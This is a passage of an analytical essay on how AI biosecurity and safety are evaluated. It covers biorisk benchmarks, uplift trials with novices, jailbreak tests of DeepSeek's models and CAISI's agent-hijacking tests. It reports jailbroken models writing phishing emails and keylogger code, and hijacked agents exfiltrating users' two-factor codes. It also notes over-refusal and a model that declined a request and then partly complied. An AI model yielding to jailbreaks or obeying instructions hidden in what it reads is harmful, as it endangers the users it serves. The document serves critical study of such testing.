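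Brent and McKelvey tested three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) by holding conversations with them. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA that anyone could buy. From this they inferred that models already released could guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The bomber is an awkward example for a paper about AI. He succeeded years before chatbots existed, which suggests that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work from the web and makes it less clear what a chatbot would have added. Brent and McKelvey could reply that few people are as persistent as he was, and that a patient tutor would help more people succeed. That is plausible, but one success cannot show it, particularly as nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. The conversations have a similar gap, because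 accurate instructions do not show that a novice could follow them in a laboratory.

### Are troubleshooting answers evidence of laboratory success?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI companies had reported about biological risk. They found the VCT much more informative than the other two public tests that developers used most. One of these, WMDP, seemed to them like a science quiz. The other, LAB-Bench, includes questions in which the model must spot errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

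Even so, Ho and Berg doubted that much can be inferred about real danger from a high VCT score. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model poses little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because question sets almost never reproduce the complications of real work.

They singled out two complications. The first is "somatic" tacit knowledge, the bodily skill that comes from doing experiments. This helps clarify the disagreement with RAND. The VCT's makers say that it tests tacit knowledge, but it can only test the kind that a virologist can write down. High scores therefore support Brent and McKelvey's claim that much unwritten know-how can be put into words, but they don't show whether a novice could do the physical work. The second complication is infrastructure. Making viruses takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, and answers to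 troubleshooting questions don't provide one.

Ho and Berg did not think these objections settled the matter, because expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that the risk was plausible enough to justify Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards as a precaution. They wanted trials in which people do physical laboratory work with and without a model, but warned that even these could overstate the risk by providing equipment that an attacker would lack, or understate it by ending long before a determined attacker would give up.

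Hendrycks and Hiscott defended the VCT as a reasonable proxy for useful ability because its questions come from real problems at the bench. They also argued, much more boldly, that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have had such skills, so offering them to hundreds of millions of chatbot users raises the probability of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. They assumed that access to good answers gives a user a virologist's skills, which is the point in dispute.

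The test's developers made a more modest claim that is easier to defend. The Center for AI Safety quotes them as saying that expert-level troubleshooting of highly dual-use methods "should itself be considered a highly dual-use technology". This claim does not depend on the advice helping novices, since it could be just as useful to a trained person with a laboratory and bad intentions.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who run SecureBio and its AI work, have since conceded in *2025 in Review* that how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk "remains an open question". The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cited the 94% result but reported significant debate about whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models matched or exceeded experts on many tests of knowledge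 relevant to biological weapons, but that some experts still saw serious obstacles for novices in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures.

### Scores in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week. The later version scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested by then. It also outscored each virologist who had taken the test on the questions that virologist had answered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to do so. The filters that normally screen biological content were off, and the model refused none of the questions, so the score reflects its ability, not what a customer could get from the finished product.

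SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 percentage points, based on at least ten runs. That is far too narrow to include the chance variation in which questions the test contains. If the 322 questions were a random sample of possible questions, the 95% margin would be about five points either way.

The model still got almost half the questions wrong. Three SecureBio specialists also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions and judged their scientific reasoning strong. But the later version misread a published paper and kept defending the mistake until its questioner pointed it out. A virologist can catch an error like that, but a novice may miss it. SecureBio thought the models' tendency to withhold practical detail probably limited how much they could help novices, but that their broader research advice might still be useful to experienced people.

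SecureBio has built further question sets since the VCT. The same version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on molecular biology methods, 64.7% on work with especially worrying human pathogens and 53.2% on very rare expert knowledge. SecureBio puts it at the 100th percentile on all three, although one expert who answered only two questions scored higher on the last set.

Refusals make some of these comparisons hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered, but those may not have been typical. In separate tests where models worked as agents on biological design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then supplied part of the solution.

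SecureBio has since run the VCT on a newer OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a launch candidate and a "railfree" version, a helpful-only model that outside researchers could not get with an ordinary paid account.

As developers rely more on these tests, they have more reason to train models to pass them. SecureBio keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on the private and shared questions. A model that had learned the shared questions should do worse on the private ones. SecureBio also forbids companies from training on its tests and checks whether questions have leaked. It has a financial tie to the companies it assesses, because it licenses tests to several of them and sometimes asks them to cover its costs, but it says no payment depends on the results.

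## Trials that measure whether people do better with a model

Question sets compare a model with experts, but safety researchers worry mostly about novices who would otherwise rely on a search engine. To measure how much a model helps novices, they randomly assign people to work with a model or with the internet alone, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. Random assignment tends to spread talent and experience evenly across the groups, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference to the model.

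That difference is called uplift. It depends on whether people ask the model useful questions, whether they notice its mistakes, and whether they could have found the same information elsewhere. A question set tests none of this, because the model answers an expert's questions with no user involved.

### RAND's attack-planning exercise

In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report on a trial in which teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The trial used four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and each of the other two also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023, which RAND did not name.

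RAND wanted each team to include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models, so most teams were not complete novices. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and scored the plans again.

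RAND combined each plan's biological score $b$ and operational score $o$ into a viability score, $\sqrt{b \times o}$. An attack needs both parts to work, so a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.0.

Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52 for viability, and plans from the teams with chatbots averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan in either group reached the satisfactory range, which starts at 7.

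The chat logs and debriefings suggest why the chatbots did not help more. One refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The other answered more readily, but checking its answers took time. RAND did not test versions without safeguards, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbots gave little help because the models were weak or because their refusals worked.

Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on one of the scenarios. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last. The other team, whose members were skilled at jailbreaks, got the highest score, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to careful reading of academic papers. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers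 concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered more than access to a chatbot.

### What 12 teams could have detected

RAND acknowledged that its sample could detect a difference of about one point, and that it would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. The published scores suggest it would need about 16 times as many at the usual 5% significance level. Based on those scores, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a chatbot runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

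One point is a large difference on this scale, since the best and worst internet-only plans were 1.33 points apart. It is also roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, so the trial would have missed a true effect of one point about half the time. Because there were just four internet-only teams, one unusual team could shift the whole comparison, and one of them used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario.

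RAND nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. The chat logs are the better evidence for this, because the researchers found no critical information in them that gave the chatbot teams a meaningful advantage. The scores alone can't support the conclusion, because a trial this small would often find no significant difference even if chatbots helped noticeably. RAND wrote that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the findings of this trial and another recent one should not be considered conclusive.

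### A trial in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could carry out physical laboratory work, which a written plan cannot show. Between June and August 2025, 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

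Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The control group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

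The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models managed this, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates is

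$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 2.6. The models could therefore have cut success to a quarter or more than doubled it.

| Task | Success with the internet alone | Success with models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
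| Producing virus particles (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

(For some tasks Hong and colleagues give only the difference and the ratio between the groups, from which the percentages here follow.)

The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner than those without. Their success rate was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%), but excluding people who dropped out can bias a comparison. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily because they test only for a benefit, and did not correct for testing several tasks.

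### Why the trial proves neither safety nor uplift

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help.

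The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there was a 95% probability that the true value was in that range and an 85.5% probability that it was above 1, meaning that access raised the success rate. People with language models also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

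A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. But the pooled analysis can't establish uplift, because it was not part of the original plan and its interval includes zero and some negative effects.

The upper end of the interval is more informative, because it suggests that mid-2025 models did not multiply novices' average success on such tasks by much more than 2.6. That counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's assumption that a chatbot effectively gives its users a virologist's skills, since 73 of the 77 people who had models did not complete the core tasks. A modest multiplier could still matter if many people tried, and the trial does not measure how much models help people who already have laboratory training.

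As Ho and Berg warned, a laboratory trial can overstate or understate the risk. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials and simplified some of the work, which could overstate it, but they also stopped after eight weeks and banned study outside the sessions, which could understate it. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

More than half of the control group, who had only the internet, learned to grow human cells, although the researchers had expected this to be hard without a mentor. This fits Brent and McKelvey's view that people can learn much supposedly tacit knowledge from written or recorded material. The control group's success also leaves less room for a chatbot to improve results.

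### Trials on written and computer tasks

The gains are much larger when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study came from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. Some participants could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet.

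Overall, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1, which would mean no difference.

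On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the virologists' average of about 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, and experts scored 31.0%. The comparison with experts favours the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The design is also weaker than that of the laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds to do the programming tasks with or without models. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, including the virology test, and they alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. Alternating lets researchers compare each person with themselves, but it isn't random assignment. Some participants had evaluated language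 models before, which may have made them better than most novices at getting useful answers.

People did no better with models on one set of tasks, a virology design challenge, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues think this was because everyone received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

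Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is not enough to support their conclusion that safeguards hardly impede misuse, because many of the questions were ordinary test items that a model may have had no reason to refuse.

### How expert-level scores and small laboratory gains fit together

Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists, but models probably gave them only a modest advantage. This is partly because people often fail to get a model's best answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 49.2% on a test of molecular biology, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Many novices tried to check the models' answers, and some may have rejected correct ones.

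A test question also describes the problem in an expert's words and includes the details that matter. A novice whose cell culture is dying has to notice what is wrong and decide what to tell the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants given models never uploaded an image to one.

Even with good advice, people still had to do the manual work themselves. Both those with models and those without named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

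The models also made mistakes that troubleshooting questions would not reveal. For DNA assembly, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People using them first requested materials sooner than the control group did, but requested the right ones at a similar rate. Unlike a test scored by the number of correct answers, a project fails if any essential step fails. Only about one in six people with models succeeded at DNA assembly, so help with the other core tasks could not have raised their overall completion rate above that.

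Some of these obstacles may last longer than others. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors when analysing sequences, and that people will probably become better at using models. Both changes could increase uplift even if novices' manual skills stay the same. But someone who does not know how to handle cells would still need practice, or a better way of being shown how. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells, so more use of the same models might not have helped.

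## Company and academic tests of DeepSeek-R1 after its release

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025, outside testers published their first results within two weeks. They could work this quickly because nearly all of them ran refusal tests rather than trials with volunteers, which take months.

### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in a long written chain of steps before answering. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* dates the release to 20 January and reports that about 12 million people downloaded the chatbot in two days. DeepSeek also published the model's weights.

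The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also released distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some testers tested only a distilled version but published the results under the name "DeepSeek" or "DeepSeek-R1".

DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training in a final stage meant to make it more helpful and less harmful. The company published its main account of R1's safety eight months after the release, in the Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The security companies that tested R1 in January cited no safety scores from DeepSeek.

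The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains a safety report covering six public benchmarks and DeepSeek's in-house tests, as well as the model's safety in several languages and against jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues rated the safety of R1 alone as "moderate", comparable with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They rated R1 higher when combined with the "risk control system" that DeepSeek runs on its official service. People who download the weights do not get that system. They also acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that anyone could weaken the model's protections by fine-tuning it.

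### Cisco's 50 prompts

On 31 January, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought, reported that they had jailbroken R1 on all 50 harmful requests they tested. They drew the requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 in categories such as cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak. Software then checked whether R1 had refused, and people verified the successful jailbreaks. The testing cost less than $50 in total.

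Cisco ran the same test on five other models. According to ITPro, these were Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Futurism gives an attack success rate of 96% for Llama and 26% for o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Claude. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reports 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist. That figure is almost certainly GPT-4o's, since readers commenting under Cisco's chart attributed it to ChatGPT.

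The Wilson formula gives a rough idea of how much these rates could owe to the choice of 50 prompts.

| Model | Prompts with a working jailbreak | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

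R1 was clearly easier to jailbreak than Claude or o1-preview. But Llama resisted only two more of the 50 prompts than R1 did, a difference that could easily be chance, and GPT-4o resisted only seven. Cisco nevertheless wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models".

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, might have compromised R1's safety, but its test offers little support for this. The other reasoning model, o1-preview, was the most resistant, and Llama, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. As one reader commented under the post, DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into safety.

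### Enkrypt AI's ratios

On the same day, the security company Enkrypt AI (2025) announced that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to generate harmful content. Its *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives the figures behind this claim and compares R1 with o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

R1 produced harmful content, such as help with planning crimes or obtaining illegal weapons, in 45% of tests. That was 11 times o1's rate, 6 times Claude's and 2.5 times GPT-4o's, which implies rates of about 4%, 7.5% and 18%. In tests that asked for malicious software, R1 complied 78% of the time. This was 4.5 times as often as o1 but only 1.25 times as often as GPT-4o, which implies a rate of about 62% for GPT-4o. As in Cisco's test, the gap between R1 and OpenAI's models depends greatly on which model is used for comparison.

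Enkrypt AI did not publish the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. A ratio is especially unstable when its denominator is small. If there had been 100 prompts, o1 would have given about four harmful answers, and two more would have reduced the elevenfold difference to 7.5-fold.

The published examples also raise doubts about what Enkrypt AI counted as harmful. In one, the company asked for a blog post about persuasion in terrorist recruitment, and R1 wrote about understanding and countering the recruiters' tactics. In another, from the malware tests, R1 wrote a short program for the old operating system DOS that stays in memory after it finishes. Some early viruses did this, but so did many ordinary utilities. Enkrypt AI presumably chose these examples to illustrate the danger, so its totals may include many answers of little use to a criminal.

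### Unit 42 and the Wall Street Journal

In *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes testing DeepSeek with three jailbreak techniques that work over several turns of a conversation. The model refused a direct request for a phishing email but wrote one when jailbroken. The jailbreaks also produced code for recording a victim's keystrokes and instructions for making a petrol bomb. The model's first answers were often too general to use, and became specific only after the testers asked follow-up questions.

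Unit 42 tested a distilled model and wrote that it had no reason to expect the web-hosted versions to behave differently. DeepSeek's account of its risk control system gives a reason to expect a difference. Unit 42 claimed "high bypass/jailbreak rates" but published no rates and no results for other companies' models. It accepted that much of the information the model gave was already easy to find online, but argued that a model could still help criminals by putting it together in a usable form.

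The Wall Street Journal ran its own tests of R1 and collected results from security companies, including Unit 42. *DeepSeek Offers Bioweapon, Self-Harm Information* (Schechner, 2025), which Mint reprinted on 10 February, reported that R1 was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The testers obtained a manifesto defending Hitler and a social media campaign encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. Schechner also noted that DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that had signed a safety commitment with a government ministry in late 2024, including a pledge to test their models.

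R1 had some working safeguards. According to Tech Monitor, it refused a reporter's direct request to describe the Holocaust as a hoax, and it directed people who asked about suicide to emergency hotlines. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, exaggerated when he told the Journal that R1 lacked "minimum guardrails", since his own team's screenshot shows R1 refusing the phishing request. Rubin also said the team jailbroke R1 much faster than other models, which is more plausible, but Unit 42's write-up gives no timings.

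### Academic comparisons

The academic test with the largest published sample found a much lower failure rate. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), from two Spanish universities, sent 1,260 prompts to R1 and o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. An automatic tool generated three prompts for every combination of 14 kinds of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and the researchers checked every answer it marked as unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). R1 did worst on financial and property crime.

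This comparison favoured OpenAI in two ways. Arrieta and colleagues didn't have the hardware for the full R1, so they ran the 70-billion-parameter distilled version on their own server with no outside filter. They could use o3-mini only through OpenAI's interface, which rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts as policy violations, apparently before the model processed them. They counted these rejections as safe answers, so o3-mini's results include the effect of a filter that R1 didn't have.

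The filter rejected 565 prompts, and o3-mini gave unsafe answers to 15 of the remaining 695, or 2.2%. That is still far below R1's 12%, but the filter had probably removed the worst requests, so the two rates are not based on equally difficult prompts. The researchers called their results preliminary and warned that judgements of harm vary between cultures, giving civilian use of firearms as an example.

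Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is a better test of Cisco's suggestion that reasoning training may weaken refusals than Cisco's own test, because DeepSeek built both models on the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. But the two models may have had different safety training, so reasoning training may not be the cause.

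The same study found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta. Unlike the other findings, this one shows a capability, because R1 could do part of an attacker's work.

Most of these tests used English prompts and categories of harm that Western researchers had defined. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested R1 and V3 in Chinese, using categories from the Chinese government's safety standard for generative AI. The researchers acknowledged that their choice of prompts and grading rules would inevitably bias the results, which is also true of the English tests.

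### The claim about biological weapons

On 5 February 2025, *ChinaTalk* published an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek (Schneider, 2025). Amodei said that Anthropic tests whether models can generate information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other that Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". He did not name the model, but much of the interview was about R1.

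According to the ChinaTalk transcript, he said, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but thought they might be later that year or the next. His claim was mainly about missing safeguards. He did not say how much hard-to-find information the model had produced, or whether it was accurate.

Amodei gave no figures, sample or description of the method, so outsiders could not check the claim. He also had a stake in the claim, since DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he used the interview to argue for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. But Anthropic had experience with such tests, and someone trying only to discredit a rival would have had little reason to add that its model was not yet dangerous.

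Other evidence from early 2025 is inconclusive. The Wall Street Journal's testers obtained instructions from R1 for modifying bird flu, but a virologist would have to judge whether they were correct or useful. Enkrypt AI reported a 13% success rate in its "CBRN" tests, 3.5 times the rate for o1 and Claude 3 Opus. The abbreviation normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but Enkrypt AI's tests covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, so the figure combines questions about biological weapons with questions about hacking.

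Enkrypt AI's published example from this category is an explanation of how mustard gas damages DNA. *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025) calls the explanation "a clear biosecurity threat". But mustard gas is a chemical weapon, and knowing how it damages DNA does not tell anyone how to make it.

The Virology Capabilities Test would be more rigorous evidence, and eWeek lists DeepSeek among the developers whose models were tested, but the test measures what models know, not whether they refuse to answer.

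### What an attack success rate measures

Cisco's 100% and Arrieta and colleagues' 12% look contradictory, but they answer different questions. Cisco counted a request as a success if its program found any jailbreak that worked. Arrieta and colleagues sent each prompt once, without searching for a wording that would succeed. Suppose that every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of getting a harmful answer. The chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts would be

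$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed 92% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real requests vary in difficulty and attempts are not independent. But it shows that a model that refuses most harmful requests can still comply almost every time if someone keeps trying. Cisco did not publish how many attempts its program made.

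Neither percentage measures how much harm the answers could do. A refusal test usually gives equal weight to an insult, a false news story and working instructions for a weapon if the model complies. To find out whether a harmful answer matters, someone has to check that it is correct and measure the uplift it gives. RAND's attack-planning exercise and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tried to measure uplift, but none of the early tests of R1 did.

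A low attack success rate can be misleading too, because a model that refuses almost everything will score well. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave 16 combinations of models and agent software 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many of the systems refused hazardous tasks no more often than legitimate ones. The early tests of R1 by Cisco, Enkrypt AI, and Arrieta and colleagues used only harmful requests, so they could not show whether the models that looked safest also refused legitimate requests.

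Results for hosted models also go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that some models' responses changed dramatically during the three months its researchers spent finishing their evaluation.

Anyone with the necessary skill and hardware can download R1 and fine-tune away its refusals, so a determined attacker who can do this would gain little from R1 being easier to jailbreak than Llama, another open-weight model. The difference matters more to casual users and to businesses that build products on R1. By February 2025, according to Tech Monitor, the carmaker Great Wall Motor had put DeepSeek's technology in its vehicle system and China's three main telecoms companies were working with DeepSeek.

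### The testers' commercial interests

The companies that ran the first tests sell AI security products to businesses, so they had something to gain from persuading readers that R1 was unsafe without extra protection. Cisco described its method as similar to the one in its AI Defense product and advised businesses to use third-party guardrails. Enkrypt AI, which calls itself the world's leading AI security and compliance platform, recommended guardrails and continuous automated testing. Unit 42, which is part of Palo Alto Networks, ended its findings with an advertisement for that company's products.

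The academic work also had a link to one of DeepSeek's competitors. Arrieta and colleagues disclosed that they had access to o3-mini through OpenAI's early-access safety testing programme.

Cisco, Enkrypt AI, and Arrieta and colleagues used different prompts and grading methods, and each found R1 much less resistant than an OpenAI reasoning model, so that ranking is fairly secure despite the testers' interests. Those interests are a better reason to question how the testers presented their results, since "100%" and "11 times" made better headlines than Llama's 96% or the modest gap between R1 and GPT-4o on malware.

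### V4-Pro in 2026

Tests of DeepSeek's later models include a US government evaluation and a test of V4-Pro by the research organisation FAR.AI in May 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent V4-Pro requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every harmful request they made directly.

Struppek and colleagues then tried three kinds of jailbreak, none of which needed expertise in machine learning. One succeeded every time, and the other two succeeded 99.6% of the time. They estimated that the attacks would take a person between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare. The jailbreak that succeeded every time had already been shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes.

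FAR.AI also addressed one of the gaps in the early tests of R1. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, so a high success rate can exaggerate the danger. Struppek and colleagues found that V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks while jailbroken. This suggests that the harmful answers were competent, although it does not measure uplift. FAR.AI's published summary omits the number of prompts and any results for other companies' models, so it does not establish whether V4-Pro was unusually vulnerable to jailbreaks.

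Struppek and colleagues ran the attacks through DeepSeek's official interface, so any protection the company had added there failed to stop them. DeepSeek could still block the public jailbreak on its own service, but not in downloaded copies of V4-Pro.

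## Government evaluations of DeepSeek's models

On 30 September 2025, eight months after R1's release, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its tests of DeepSeek's models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Earlier that year, the department had renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute and changed its priorities, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US innovation policy.

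President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI also had to assess the use of foreign AI systems, their security vulnerabilities and any "malign foreign influence" they might carry. In a 1 August letter (Office of Senator Young, 2025), senators had asked the Commerce Department to check Chinese open models such as R1 for backdoors that could give spies hidden access.

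CAISI tested the original R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. It compared them with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Of the US models, only gpt-oss has open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, so the other six presumably covered security and political censorship.

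*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' services. This can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other models tested.

### Hijacked agents and jailbroken models

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. When CAISI tested this in a simulated environment, some agents obeyed the instructions and sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over the user's login details. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI found to be DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on leading US models.

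In one test, according to Ticong, R1 tried to send out the user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for US models. NIST's summary does not include the number of attempts.

Hijacking isn't a dangerous capability, since any agent that can send email can send a phishing email. It also differs from the safeguard failures in the early tests of R1, because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful and is usually the victim.

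US agents are vulnerable too. OpenAI has reported that CAISI took over one of its agents about half the time by combining a hijacking attack with ordinary software flaws. Attacks designed for a particular system tend to work much better than standard ones. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the hijacking attacks from earlier tests, but new attacks written for that model succeeded far more often. The 4% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker could hijack a US agent.

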